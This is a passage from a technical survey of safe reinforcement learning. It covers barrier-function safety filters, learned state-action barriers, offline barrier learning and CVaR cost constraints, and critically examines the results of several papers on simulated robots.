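where m = (1 − η)^K h(x₀)/δ, s = Sσ²/δ² and S = 1 + (1 − η)² + … + (1 − η)^(2K−2). If larger falls are possible, the bound gains K times their probability.

With h(x₀) = 1, σ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and K = 1,000, the bound is about 1.3% at η = 0 and about 25% at η = 0.001. At η = 0.01 it is close to 100%, because the condition allows the expected margin to shrink almost to zero. The bound is therefore useful over long episodes only when η is very small. Kaypak and colleagues' filter also depends on learned versions of both the model and h.

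### What the Koopman filter achieved

Kushwaha and Biron tested their method with three random seeds per task. In the cart-pole tasks, the cart had to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre. In HalfCheetah and Walker, simulated robots had to run or walk within a speed limit. The table compares the filter with plain SAC and with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the expected total cost through an adaptive multiplier.

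| Task | Method | Return | Safety cost | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | Koopman filter | 88.6 | 9.6 | 0% |
| | SAC | 88.5 | 9.6 | 23.0% |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 34.0 | 1.7 | 20.4% |
| CartPole, tracking | Koopman filter | 97.0 | 23.9 | 0% |
| | SAC | 95.6 | 28.4 | 35.0% |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 20.8 | 3.4 | 33.2% |
| HalfCheetah | Koopman filter | 2,290 | 191 | 82.8% |
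| | SAC | 7,741 | 979 | 97.9% |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 6,781 | 977 | 97.7% |
| Walker | Koopman filter | 2,607 | 66 | 37.0% |
| | SAC | 3,803 | 778 | 77.8% |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,801 | 33 | 3.3% |

On CartPole the margin was only 0.0009, and Kushwaha and Biron credit this accuracy for the absence of violations. Other results in the paper make that absence hard to interpret. In the balancing task, the filtered policy has the same safety cost as plain SAC, which violated the limit in 23% of steps. The reported minimum of h is about 1.94 when balancing and 1.81 when tracking, but neither barrier can exceed 0.4 within the limit of 0.2 metres either side.

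All of this could be because the filter's barrier, and the violation count based on it, used a much wider position limit than the safety cost did. The filter would then rarely have needed to intervene, which would also explain why it did so in only 0.02% of steps. The published numbers can't show whether this happened, so the count of zero violations is weak evidence that the filter kept the cart within 0.2 metres.

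The safety cost and violation rate columns are also inconsistent for the two robots. For SAC and SAC-Lagrangian, the safety cost is 1,000 times the violation rate. For the Koopman filter on HalfCheetah, the same calculation would give 828, but the cost is 191.

A simulated quadrotor shows how slack can weaken a filter without anyone noticing. A barrier on height alone gave the action almost no influence on the next h, so Kushwaha and Biron added vertical speed to the barrier. This raised the length of a, the vector that multiplies u in the constraint, from 0.00005 to 0.0022. But with a squared slack penalty of weight w, the filter corrects only a fraction

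2w‖a‖²/(1 + 2w‖a‖²)

of any shortfall in the barrier condition, if the actuator limits don't interfere. For w = 10,000 and ‖a‖ = 0.0022 that is about 9%, with slack making up the rest. Violations in the tracking task did fall, from 12.5% of steps with SAC to 0.4%. SAC with a simple reward penalty got them down to 0.7% and had a higher return.

HalfCheetah and Walker had much larger margins, 1.782 and 0.698. Their speed changes abruptly when their feet hit the ground, and the linear model can't predict this. Adding more bump functions didn't help much. At η = 0.9, the HalfCheetah margin requires a robot running at constant speed to stay about 1.98 below the limit, in the simulator's units. The lowest h was about −18.8 for HalfCheetah and −7.8 for Walker, so both robots went far over the limit.

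Kushwaha and Biron explain part of this by saying that when h is well below zero, every action trivially satisfies the constraint and the filter switches off. This repeats the slip about the infinite margin. At h = −7.81, Walker's condition is

h(x̂′) ≥ 0.1 × (−7.81) + 0.698 ≈ −0.08

The right-hand side is negative, but to meet the condition the robot would have to lose almost all its excess speed in a single step. This is nearly impossible, so the filter has to use slack. The other explanation, that a large margin makes the constraint infeasible while the robot is still safe, is correct.

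They also varied η on Walker, with one seed for each new value. At 0.7, the filter overrode the actor in 85% of steps. Violations fell to 6.7%, but the return fell to about 26 because the robot had barely learned to walk. At 0.5, the return was 3,405, but violations occurred in 84.5% of steps and the filter intervened in only 6.2%. A smaller η is stricter inside the safe set but more lenient outside it, so a robot that is already speeding gets a weaker correction. At h = −7.81, for example, the next h has to reach only about −3.2 when η is 0.5.

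Kushwaha and Biron recommend checking ρ before training, because tasks with small margins had few violations and those with large margins had many. That is reasonable, but ρ has the units of h, so comparing its raw values across tasks mixes metres with metres per second. A more useful check is whether ρ/η is small compared with the width of the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron also acknowledge that the filter looks only one step ahead and that someone has to write a suitable barrier for each task.

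### Why a changing policy breaks the calibration

Conformal prediction assumes that future errors resemble the calibration errors. Kushwaha and Biron calibrated on random actions before training, and they acknowledge that this assumption generally fails once the policy starts to learn. On Walker, for example, every value of η looked safe after 150,000 steps because the robot couldn't yet move fast. Differences between the values appeared only after it had learned to run.

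Recalibrating on newer data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a new margin changes the filter's actions, which changes the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which this circularity destroys the guarantee. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and the system starts at a random point between 0 and 1.

Suppose the calibration policy always applies u = −1. The true state then increases, so every calibration run is safe. Over one unit of time, the 90% quantile of the largest model error is

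r = 1 + 1.9e ≈ 6.16

With h = x and γ = 1, the filter now requires u ≥ 6.16 − x. On the true system, every action that meets this condition pushes the state down, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.2 units of time, despite the apparent guarantee of 90% safety.

A larger margin makes things worse. At x = 0 the filter's action is at least r, and the model error is twice the action, so the error is always larger than r. The example is extreme because the model gets the direction of the control wrong, but a milder version of the problem can occur whenever the error depends on the action.

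Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by updating the margin r between episodes and limiting how much each update can increase the error. They collect calibration runs under the current policy, then use a sensitivity analysis of the trajectories to bound the effect of changing r. Suppose, for example, that raising r by some amount can raise the error score by at most half that amount. If the current margin is 0.010 and the new runs give a quantile of 0.012, a margin of 0.012 isn't enough, because the change itself could raise the error to 0.013. The smallest sufficient margin is 0.014, since 0.012 + ½ × (0.014 − 0.010) = 0.014.

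The analysis assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that only the starting state is random, and that only the policy's margin changes. SAC also changes the nominal actions, at nearly every step. An off-policy learner could apply the idea by training a new actor on old data in the background while a frozen actor and filter control the system, then recalibrating the margin before each replacement. The replay buffer can supply data for learning the model, but old transitions alone can't calibrate the margin for a new policy.

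Kushwaha and Biron suggest two other remedies: weighting the calibration data to match the new policy, or adjusting the margin online. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that weighting requires estimating probability ratios, and that online adjustment generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control.

### Keeping the filter feasible

The Koopman theorem also assumes that the QP never needs slack. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) removes this assumption for systems with known dynamics. Its method builds the barrier from a backup policy, as Ames and colleagues do, but learns most of that policy.

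The construction begins with a small base set around a resting point and a simple linear controller that provably keeps the system inside it. A backup policy is then trained to bring the system into the base set from elsewhere without breaking a constraint. Its training value is βᴺ if the system arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it fails, with β between 0 and 1, which favors short safe routes. At each decision, the filter simulates the backup policy over a fixed horizon. A state belongs to the backup set if the simulated path stays safe and ends in the base set.

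The guarantee does not require verifying the learned backup policy. A poor policy shrinks the backup set because fewer states pass the simulation, but the guarantee still holds for the states that pass. The backup action always satisfies the filter's constraints and the actuator limits, so the QP has a solution without slack everywhere in the backup set.

The main safety theorem says that any task policy, trained or untrained, is safe behind this filter if the system starts in the backup set. Other theorems say that:

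- A suitable base set exists if the system has a resting point strictly inside the constraints that linear feedback can stabilise.
- The best policy behind the filter is the best of all safe policies only if the backup set's constraints allow one of those best policies.
- Filtered neural networks can approximate any continuous policy that meets the constraints, given a sufficiently expressive network.

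These results require an exact, deterministic, control-affine model. The theorems also use constraints along the whole simulated path, but the software checks a finite number of points and relies on smoothness and fast sampling to cover the gaps. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations, but the constraints would then be approximate and need extra margins.

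Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle and on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor had to follow a loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. Over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes each, neither system violated a constraint. The quadrotor's average position error was 0.59 metres with the learned backup policy and 1.34 metres with a hand-designed one, because the learned policy could recover from more states near the ceiling. A decision took 0.62 milliseconds. When they removed the filter after training, no episode was safe.

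The tests used the same dynamics as the filter, so they provide little evidence about the effects of model error. Adding a margin for this error would also bring back the feasibility problem. At the edge of the backup set, the backup action may only just satisfy a constraint, so tightening that constraint could leave no allowed action. The designer would have to include the margin when constructing the backup set.

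### What to log

An engineer who wants to know whether a guarantee held needs more than a count of violations. At every step the log should contain:

- the state, the nominal action and the executed action;
- for each barrier, the current h, the predicted next h, the measured next h and the margin ρ;
- the slack, and whether the solver finished or an emergency action took over;
- the version of the actor, the model and the filter;
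- the physical quantity that the constraint limits, measured separately from h, including its worst value between samples.

If the current h is non-negative, the slack is zero and the measured next h is at most ρ below its prediction, the barrier condition follows by arithmetic. Each kind of exception points to a different fault:

| Entry in the log | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Positive slack | No allowed action met the condition, or the slack penalty was too weak |
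| Next h more than ρ below its prediction | The margin was too small for this policy or state |
| Zero slack and a covered error, but the barrier condition failed | A software or logging error |
| h stayed non-negative, but the system broke the physical limit | A wrong barrier, or a violation between samples |

The first two entries matter even when nothing goes wrong physically, because the system then stayed safe without the guarantee. The last entry would have helped with the CartPole results, because a separate record of the cart's position would show which limit the filter enforced.

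Intervention rates are hard to interpret without the other figures. A rate near zero can mean that the actor has learned to be safe, or that the filter is too weak to change anything, as Walker's 6.2% at η = 0.5 suggests. A robot that hardly moves can also have a low violation rate, so the log should include the return. Averages over training can hide a dangerous early phase, so Kushwaha and Biron plot the minimum of h for each training episode.

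To test a claimed failure rate, the engineer should freeze the actor, model and filter and run independent episodes from the intended starting states. If 149 episodes pass without a failure, the true failure rate is below 2% with 95% confidence. If any of the three components changes later, the engineer has to start the count again.

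## Learning a barrier from stored transitions

The filters described so far need a barrier function h and a model that predicts its value at the next state. Sometimes neither is available. For example, a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets must not spill them, but no one has a formula for how close the bag is to spilling or how it deforms in the gripper. A learner can still estimate the barrier and the effect of an action together, as one function of state and action, from the same kind of transitions that train an ordinary critic.

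### A barrier over states and actions

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, call such a function a state-action CBF. Let H(x, u) be this function, with their sign reversed so that larger values are safer. It comes with a safe set that has three properties:

- Every state in the set obeys the constraints.
- Every state in the set has an allowed action with H(x, u) ≥ 0.
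- Every such action leads to another state in the set.

A system that starts in the safe set stays there if it executes only actions with H(x, u) ≥ 0. The filter evaluates H at candidate actions and, from those that meet this condition, picks the one nearest to the nominal action, without predicting the resulting states. For the point approaching the wall, H(x, u) = 1 − x − 0.1u has the required properties. This function includes the dynamics, but a learner can fit it without modeling them separately.

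He et al. argue that a filter with a separate model and barrier is affected by errors in both. However, the single function has more inputs than h, so it takes more data to learn. It also need not be linear in u, so the filter is no longer a QP. On their simulated vehicle, a general-purpose solver still found each filtered action in under 3 milliseconds on average.

### The training target

Let ℓ(x) be a function that is non-negative exactly where the state breaks no rule, such as the distance to a wall. It describes only the constraint set, so it is much easier to write down than h. Now define H(x, u) as the lowest value ℓ will ever take if the system applies u now and the best possible actions afterwards. This function satisfies

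H(x, u) = min{ℓ(x), max H(x′, u′)}

where the maximum is over the allowed next actions u′. An ordinary critic adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. Here the minimum prevents that.

A toy car is at distance d from a wall and has a speed v of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves toward the wall at its new speed. We set ℓ = d, so the car crashes when d is negative. The car starts at d = 2 with v = 2. If it brakes, it moves to d = 1 at speed 1, then brakes again and stops there, so H is 1. If it holds its speed, it reaches d = 0 at speed 2. It has not crashed yet, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will move to d = −1 on the next step, so H is −1.

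A learner can find the second value by replaying stored transitions. The transition from (0, 2) to (−1, 1) under braking has a target of −1. Holding the speed at (0, 2) gives a lower value, so the best value there is −1. The transition from (2, 2) to (0, 2) then has a target of min(2, −1) = −1. These transitions could come from any policy, because the target uses the value of the best next action.

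He et al. show that the states where some action has H ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set within the constraints, so no method can keep the system safe from a larger set. For the braking car from earlier sections, with ℓ = d, the largest value of H over actions in each state is d − v²/2, the barrier an engineer would derive by hand.

The usual barrier condition follows too. Let h(x) be the largest value of H(x, u) in state x. Since H(x, u) is never above h(x′), any action with

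H(x, u) ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

gives h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x). The action with the highest H always qualifies in a safe state, so an exact H would also remove the feasibility problem, actuator limits included.

### Two ways the target can go wrong

The equation has more than one solution. For example, a constant below every value of ℓ satisfies it but makes every state count as unsafe. He and colleagues prove that any exact solution with a non-empty safe set is a valid state-action CBF, and that the intended solution is the largest. Any other exact solution therefore errs only by being too cautious. Their temporal-difference loss includes a small term that encourages large values of H, and it produced larger safe sets than fitted Q-iteration without the term. However, the proof does not cover a partly trained network, and the same term can raise H at dangerous actions.

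The more common remedy is a discount:

H(x, u) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max H(x′, u′)}

This version has a unique solution, and repeated updates converge to it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses it and credits it to Fisac and colleagues (2019).

Discounting makes H overestimate safety. Suppose a crash is unavoidable, and ℓ will stay at 2 for n steps before dropping permanently to −1. The discounted value is 2 − 3γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the crash is at least 41 steps away, so the learner wrongly classifies the state as safe. At γ = 0.999, this error occurs only when the crash is at least 406 steps away. Nakamura and colleagues subtract a small constant from H in their filter to allow for learning errors, which also offsets some of this overestimate. In He and colleagues' vehicle test, the discounted and undiscounted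 versions gave similar safe sets.

Learning the barrier during reinforcement learning predates these papers. CRABS (2021) trained a barrier certificate alongside the policy, and *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) trained a filter with Q-learning.

### A critic for a known barrier

Sometimes the designer has a function h but no model. *Certificated Actor-Critic*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), then trains an ordinary critic on the reward

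min(h(x′) − (1 − η)h(x), 0)

which is zero when a transition meets the barrier condition and negative otherwise. Because no reward is positive, a policy's value from a safe state can be zero only if every future step meets the condition. A zero value therefore certifies that the policy is safe from that state. It certifies the policy, whereas H applies to any policy behind the filter.

The actor first learns to be safe, using only this reward. It then learns the task, and each update moves in the direction that improves the task objective most without reducing the safety objective.

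On a simulated cart-pole, the actor was safe in 63% of 100 test episodes after 10,000 steps of safety training, and in all 100 after 50,000. The actor with 10,000 steps of safety training also reached 100% after 200,000 more steps in the second stage. But the actor explores without a filter, so it commits violations during training and learns from them.

The certificate is also hard to obtain from a neural network critic. Negative rewards encourage a learner to end episodes early, so Xie and colleagues use the exponential of the reward instead, which gives a perfectly safe step a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, a safe episode of 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3. A single shortfall of 0.05 in the barrier condition, even at the first step, lowers this return by about 0.05. Detecting it would require a critic accurate to one part in two thousand.

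### Labels and rare failures

If the data have labels instead of a function ℓ, the learned barrier depends on what the labels mean. The toy car at (0, 2) has not yet crashed, so a person who labels individual states will mark that state safe, and a network trained to be positive at safe states will learn to be positive there. The recursive target corrects this by passing the later crash back to (0, 2).

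He and colleagues describe an alternative to reinforcement learning that labels whole trajectories. An expert controller runs from many starting states. If a run obeys the constraints throughout and ends in a known safe region, every state on it counts as safe. Otherwise none does. This rule is cautious because another controller might have recovered from some of those states. In the vehicle test, the expert got stuck at a point inside an obstacle when it ran from one starting state. The barrier learned from the expert excluded that starting state from its safe set, and its filter failed to prevent the violation. The barrier learned by reinforcement learning steered the vehicle around the obstacle.

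As a learner becomes safer, it collects fewer unsafe transitions. If one in a thousand is unsafe, about 77% of random batches of 256 contain none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers, so a learner can draw from both. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, get a similar effect by averaging the loss separately over safe and unsafe states.

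Rebalancing batches is harmless when the dynamics are deterministic, because it changes how often a transition appears in training but not its target. When the dynamics are random, it distorts the targets. If an action causes a crash 1% of the time but crashes make up half of each batch, the critic will greatly overestimate the danger of that action.

### Actions the filter will test

A safety critic usually trains together with a safety policy trained to keep H as high as possible, which fills the buffer with cautious actions. But the filter has to evaluate the actions of a separate task policy. Nakamura and colleagues found that the critic is least reliable on those actions, so they fill half of the buffer with trajectories from the task policy and half with trajectories from the safety policy.

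For the task policy's trajectories, they also compute the target with that policy's own next action instead of taking the maximum in the equation. An action gets a low value if the task policy would make things worse afterward, even if the safety policy could still recover, so the critic becomes more cautious than the theory requires.

Their system works from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a learned world model predicts how this state changes. People label images as failed or not failed, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as ℓ. The critic then trains on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills.

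If the classifier's output ℓ is 1 for every good image and −1 for every failed one, H is also 1 or −1, and the condition H(x, u) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) allows the same actions for every η between 0 and 1. The filter then cannot slow the robot gradually, because the values don't indicate danger until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the classifier's slope moderate between good and failed examples. The penalty needs no extra labels, and it reduced the largest jump in ℓ within one step from 1.2 to 0.17.

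They support this with a theorem that bounds the steepness of the value function by a multiple of the steepness of ℓ, which shows that a smooth ℓ is enough for a smooth barrier. They also claim that a smooth ℓ is necessary, but the theorem doesn't show this because an upper bound can't rule out a smooth barrier from a steep ℓ. The evidence for this claim is experimental.

In a simulated driving task, the unfiltered policy was safe in 41% of 100 runs, and the barrier with the slope penalty made it safe in all 100. The barrier also changed actions by 45% less, on average, than a filter that switches to the safety policy whenever H falls too low.

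The robot test used the bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier, slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but the robot was more successful at its task with the smooth barrier. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, the barrier trained without the task policy's data let the robot spill in 20% of trials. The filter works by sampling actions. It checked 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds, while a version that ran the world model for each action ran out of memory at 50.

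### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the maximum in the target selects whichever next action the network overrates most, and no new data correct the error.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, drop the maximum. They learn a barrier h(x) over states with the target

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), h(x′)}

where x′ is the next state in the data. On its own, this would measure how safe the behaviour policy was. They therefore fit h with an expectile loss, which weights squared errors by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below.

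Suppose half of the recorded cars at (2, 2) braked, with a target of 1, and half held their speed, with a target of −1. Minimizing an ordinary squared loss gives an estimate of 0. With τ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.8, which is close to the value of the better action, and the learner doesn't have to evaluate any action outside the data. If only a tenth of the cars had braked, the estimate with the same τ would be 0.

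The expectile does not separate the effect of a good action from the effect of good luck. If a gust of wind caused the difference between the two outcomes, a high τ would still give 0.8, and the barrier would allow an action whose safety depends on the wind. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances can make the targets too optimistic, and they use an expectile instead of the best recorded outcome partly to limit this.

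Because this barrier depends only on the state, its QP filter still needs a model, which they learn from the same data. The table shows their results for a simulated ground vehicle over 500 episodes and five seeds. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, supplies the nominal action in every row except FISOR's. FISOR is an offline learner that estimates where safety is possible and seeks reward only there.

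| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no filter | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| With Tabbara and Sibai's barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| With V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| With V-OCBF and the true dynamics in the filter | 99.5% | 55.9 |
| With a barrier trained through the learned model | 94.6% | 46.4 |

Replacing the learned model with the true one in the filter removed about two-thirds of the failures. Using the learned model to train the barrier did more harm. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions for actions that aren't in the data.

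Tabbara and Sibai use a penalty to handle actions missing from the data. Their network must be positive at states labelled safe, be negative at states labelled unsafe, and satisfy the barrier condition on recorded transitions. For the penalty, they draw random actions at each safe state, predict the next states with a learned model, and lower the barrier's value at the predicted states where it is highest. The other loss terms keep the value up at recorded states, so it is low mainly where there are no data.

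They compared this barrier with the same network trained without the penalty, and with the in-distribution barrier of Castañeda and colleagues (2023). The in-distribution barrier learns from safe trajectories alone and treats a state as unsafe if it is reached by an action to which a cloned policy assigns low probability. The collisions in the table are averages over two imitation policies that navigate from images, and the costs are averages over five nominal policies that control simulated robots with a speed limit. A cost above 1 counts as unsafe.

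| Filter | Collisions, image navigation | Cost, Swimmer | Cost, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| Learned barrier without the penalty | 11% | 2.34 | 0.40 |
| Learned barrier with the penalty | 0% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| In-distribution barrier | 12% | 5.1 | 2.23 |

On Swimmer, two of the three filters made the robot less safe than it was with no filter. A filter can steer the system into states where its barrier is wrong.

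### A barrier that bounds the probability of failure

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier for systems with random dynamics, where perfect safety may be impossible. Their function b is low at the start and high in unsafe states. If it is at most b₀ at the start, at least b₁ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

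(b₀ + cT)/b₁

With b₀ = 0.01, b₁ = 1 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 3% for 200 steps and 11% for 1,000.

The average rise is hard to calculate because the distribution of the next state is unknown. The method, KBSE, builds b from bump-shaped functions centred on states from the replay buffer. It estimates the expected next value of b from the recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar the preceding state and action were to the current ones. This estimate is linear in the coefficients of b, so finding a barrier becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. KBSE repeats the fit until the barrier passes a validity check, and replaces exploratory actions that would break the bound.

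This estimate can use data from old policies, but the bound on the average rise has to hold for the current policy, so the barrier needs updating as the actor changes. The method also assumes that the kernel can represent the unknown dynamics. Majumdar and colleagues report that the method achieves higher reward and lower safety cost than widely used off-policy safe learners on standard simulated control tasks. Those learners also give no probability of failure for the final policy.

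### Why good classification is not enough

A learned function can classify nearly every state correctly and still not be a barrier. Suppose a network is right about every state of the toy car except (0, 2), which it marks as safe. The filter then lets the car at (2, 2) hold its speed and move to (0, 2), where every action ends in a crash. The network's accuracy over all states is a poor measure of this risk, since a policy that favours speed will drive straight to the one misclassified state. The filter adds to the risk by choosing the passing action nearest to the policy's proposed action, which favours actions that pass only because of an error.

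In a direct test, He and colleagues started a simulated vehicle from 141 states that lay inside the safe sets of both filters they compared. If the barriers had been exact, every run would have been safe.

| Nominal controller | No filter | Learned model and state barrier | State-action barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to the goal only | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Attraction, and repulsion from obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
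| DDPG | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| DDPG with a safety penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

The state-action barrier performed much better than the other filter, but five runs under DDPG violated a constraint from states it had certified. It had no such failures with the other three controllers, so testing a barrier with one policy doesn't validate it for another. He and colleagues attribute the other filter's weaker results to compounding errors. Its training labels also covered only the next 20 steps, which may have contributed.

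They also trained a task critic whose target is computed using only next actions with H ≥ 0. The resulting controller was safe in all 141 runs and had a lower task cost than DDPG with the filter (174 versus 188).

### Verification and conservative training

One reply to the objection is to check the barrier after training. If the network and the dynamics cannot change faster than a known rate, testing the barrier conditions on a fine grid is enough, as long as the test includes a margin for the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. For He and colleagues' vehicle, which has four state variables, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about 3.2 million states. Adding the two action variables raises this to about 3.6 billion state-action pairs. The simulated Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, so even ten values of each would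 give 10¹⁴ pairs. He and colleagues add that a useful bound on the rate of change is difficult to obtain for a neural network and doubtful for unknown dynamics.

They propose measuring the barrier's error and allowing for it. For the version learned from an expert, let ε be the largest violation of the training conditions, and let β, between 0 and 1, be a parameter of those conditions. The designer trains the barrier on constraints tightened by 2ε/(1 − β), and the filter accepts any action with

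H(x, u) ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β)

The filter has to be more lenient because an error in H could otherwise make it reject every action in a safe state. The tighter constraints compensate for this leniency. If ε bounds the error, the system stays within the original constraints and the filter always has a solution.

In the vehicle test, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, so the tightening had to be at least 0.18, and He and colleagues used 0.2. The vehicle's speed had to stay between 0 and 1, so no state has a margin above 0.5. With the same ε and a β above about 0.67, no state would satisfy the tightened constraints.

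The value of ε is the weak point of the guarantee. He and colleagues checked the conditions on the training samples, then used Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result to all states with high confidence. The inequality normally requires independent samples that weren't used in training, and states along one trajectory aren't independent. Even 10,000 new, independent samples without a violation would show only that fewer than about 0.03% of states violate the conditions, at 95% confidence, and one such state was enough for failure in the toy car example. The guarantee also doesn't cover the version in the table, which was trained by reinforcement learning, because its learning error has no bound.

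Conservative training takes less computation and scales to images, but it doesn't prove safety, because shrinking a safe set doesn't make it control invariant. For the toy car, the set that contains only (2, 2) lies well inside the largest safe set, yet every action takes the car out of it. Caution can also reduce performance. When one cloned policy acted from images, Tabbara and Sibai's filter cut its collisions from 36% to zero, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 98% to 86%. FISOR had almost no safety cost on Swimmer, but its normalised reward was slightly negative. Tabbara and Sibai, Tayal and colleagues, and Nakamura and colleagues all state that their learned barriers have no formal guarantee.

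### Which methods need unsafe data

If every stored state has ℓ ≥ 0, no recursive target can introduce a negative value, and a barrier that calls everything safe fits the data perfectly. Most of these methods therefore need records of failures:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Unsafe data | Model in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action CBF, reinforcement learning | The function ℓ | Needed | None |
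| State-action CBF, expert | ℓ, an expert controller and a safe end region | Needed, including failed expert runs | None |
| Certificated Actor-Critic | A barrier h | Collected during training | No filter |
| Tabbara and Sibai | Labelled states | Needed | Learned |
| V-OCBF | The function ℓ | Needed | Learned |
| Latent CBF | Labelled images | Needed | Image encoder only |
| In-distribution barrier | Safe trajectories | Not needed | Learned |

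He and colleagues write that collecting such data will inevitably violate the constraints, and suggest using a simulator, which reintroduces model error. Old accident logs are another source, but they must include the actions just before each failure and some transitions where a different action avoided it. The in-distribution barrier needs no failures because it classifies anything unfamiliar as unsafe. In Tabbara and Sibai's simplest navigation task, where the recorded paths ran close together, the method labelled many states as both safe and unsafe, and the robot reached its goal in only about 6% of runs.

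## Constraining a risk measure of total cost with off-policy data

A designer who has neither a barrier function nor a model can still assign a cost to every unsafe step and limit the total cost of an episode. The constrained Markov decision processes described earlier limit the expected total, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still produce a few very bad episodes. A constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead limits the average total cost over the worst episodes.

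### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let C be the total cost of an episode, without discounting, and let β be a fraction between 0 and 1. The value-at-risk, VaR_β(C), is the smallest number c for which C ≤ c with probability at least 1 − β. With β = 0.1, at least 90% of episodes cost no more than the VaR, but the VaR gives no information about how much the others cost. CVaR averages over the worst fraction β of episodes:

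CVaR_β(C) = (1/β) ∫ VaR_q(C) dq, with q running from 0 to β

At β = 1 this is the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the highest cost that can occur.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 episodes have a total cost of 0 and the other 10 have a total cost of 50. The mean is 5 and the CVaR at β = 0.1 is 50, so with a budget of 25, the policy satisfies a constraint on the mean but violates one on the CVaR. It would also satisfy a constraint on the VaR at β = 0.1, which is 0 despite the 10 high-cost episodes. At β = 0.2 the CVaR is exactly 25, because half of the worst 20 episodes have a total cost of 0.

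Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use a common shorter definition, the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. It agrees with the integral when costs vary continuously. In the example, however, every episode costs at least the VaR of 0, so the shorter definition gives the mean, 5. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the integral because it handles such ties. In practice they run 100 episodes and average the ten most expensive. (Ying and colleagues also label CVaR by a confidence level, so their 0.9 is β = 0.1 here.)

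The constraint CVaR_β(C) ≤ d also ensures that an episode's total cost C exceeds the budget d with probability at most β, because the VaR never exceeds the CVaR.

### A safety critic for the tail

The direct way to estimate CVaR is to run many episodes with the current policy. Ying and colleagues do this in a version of PPO, an on-policy algorithm, although they constrain the tail of the return rather than a separate cost. A replay buffer can't supply episode totals for the current policy because older policies produced the stored episodes. An off-policy learner needs an estimate that it can update one transition at a time.

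Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, train a critic to estimate the distribution of the return and then compute CVaR from that distribution with a formula. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, applied this idea to cost. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, gives SAC a safety critic made of two networks. One estimates the mean Q_c(x, u) of the discounted cost that follows an action, and the other estimates its variance V_c(x, u). If c is the cost of the current step, then

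Q_c(x, u) = c + γE[Q_c(x′, u′)]

V_c(x, u) = c² + 2γcE[Q_c(x′, u′)] + γ²E[V_c(x′, u′) + Q_c(x′, u′)²] − Q_c(x, u)²

When the state and action determine c, the second equation reduces to γ² times the sum of the average next variance and the variance of the next means. For example, suppose two next states are equally likely, with expected costs of 2 and 6 and a variance of 4 each. With γ = 1, the current variance is 4 + 4 = 8. Old transitions can train both networks, just as they train SAC's reward critic.

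Yang and colleagues then treat the cost as normally distributed, which gives

Γ(x, u) = Q_c(x, u) + k√V_c(x, u), where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor k is about 0.2 at β = 0.9, 0.8 at β = 0.5 and 1.75 at β = 0.1. The actor minimises

τ log π(u|x) − Q(x, u) + λΓ(x, u)

where τ is SAC's temperature. The multiplier λ rises while the average of Γ over replayed states is above the budget, and falls towards zero while it is below.

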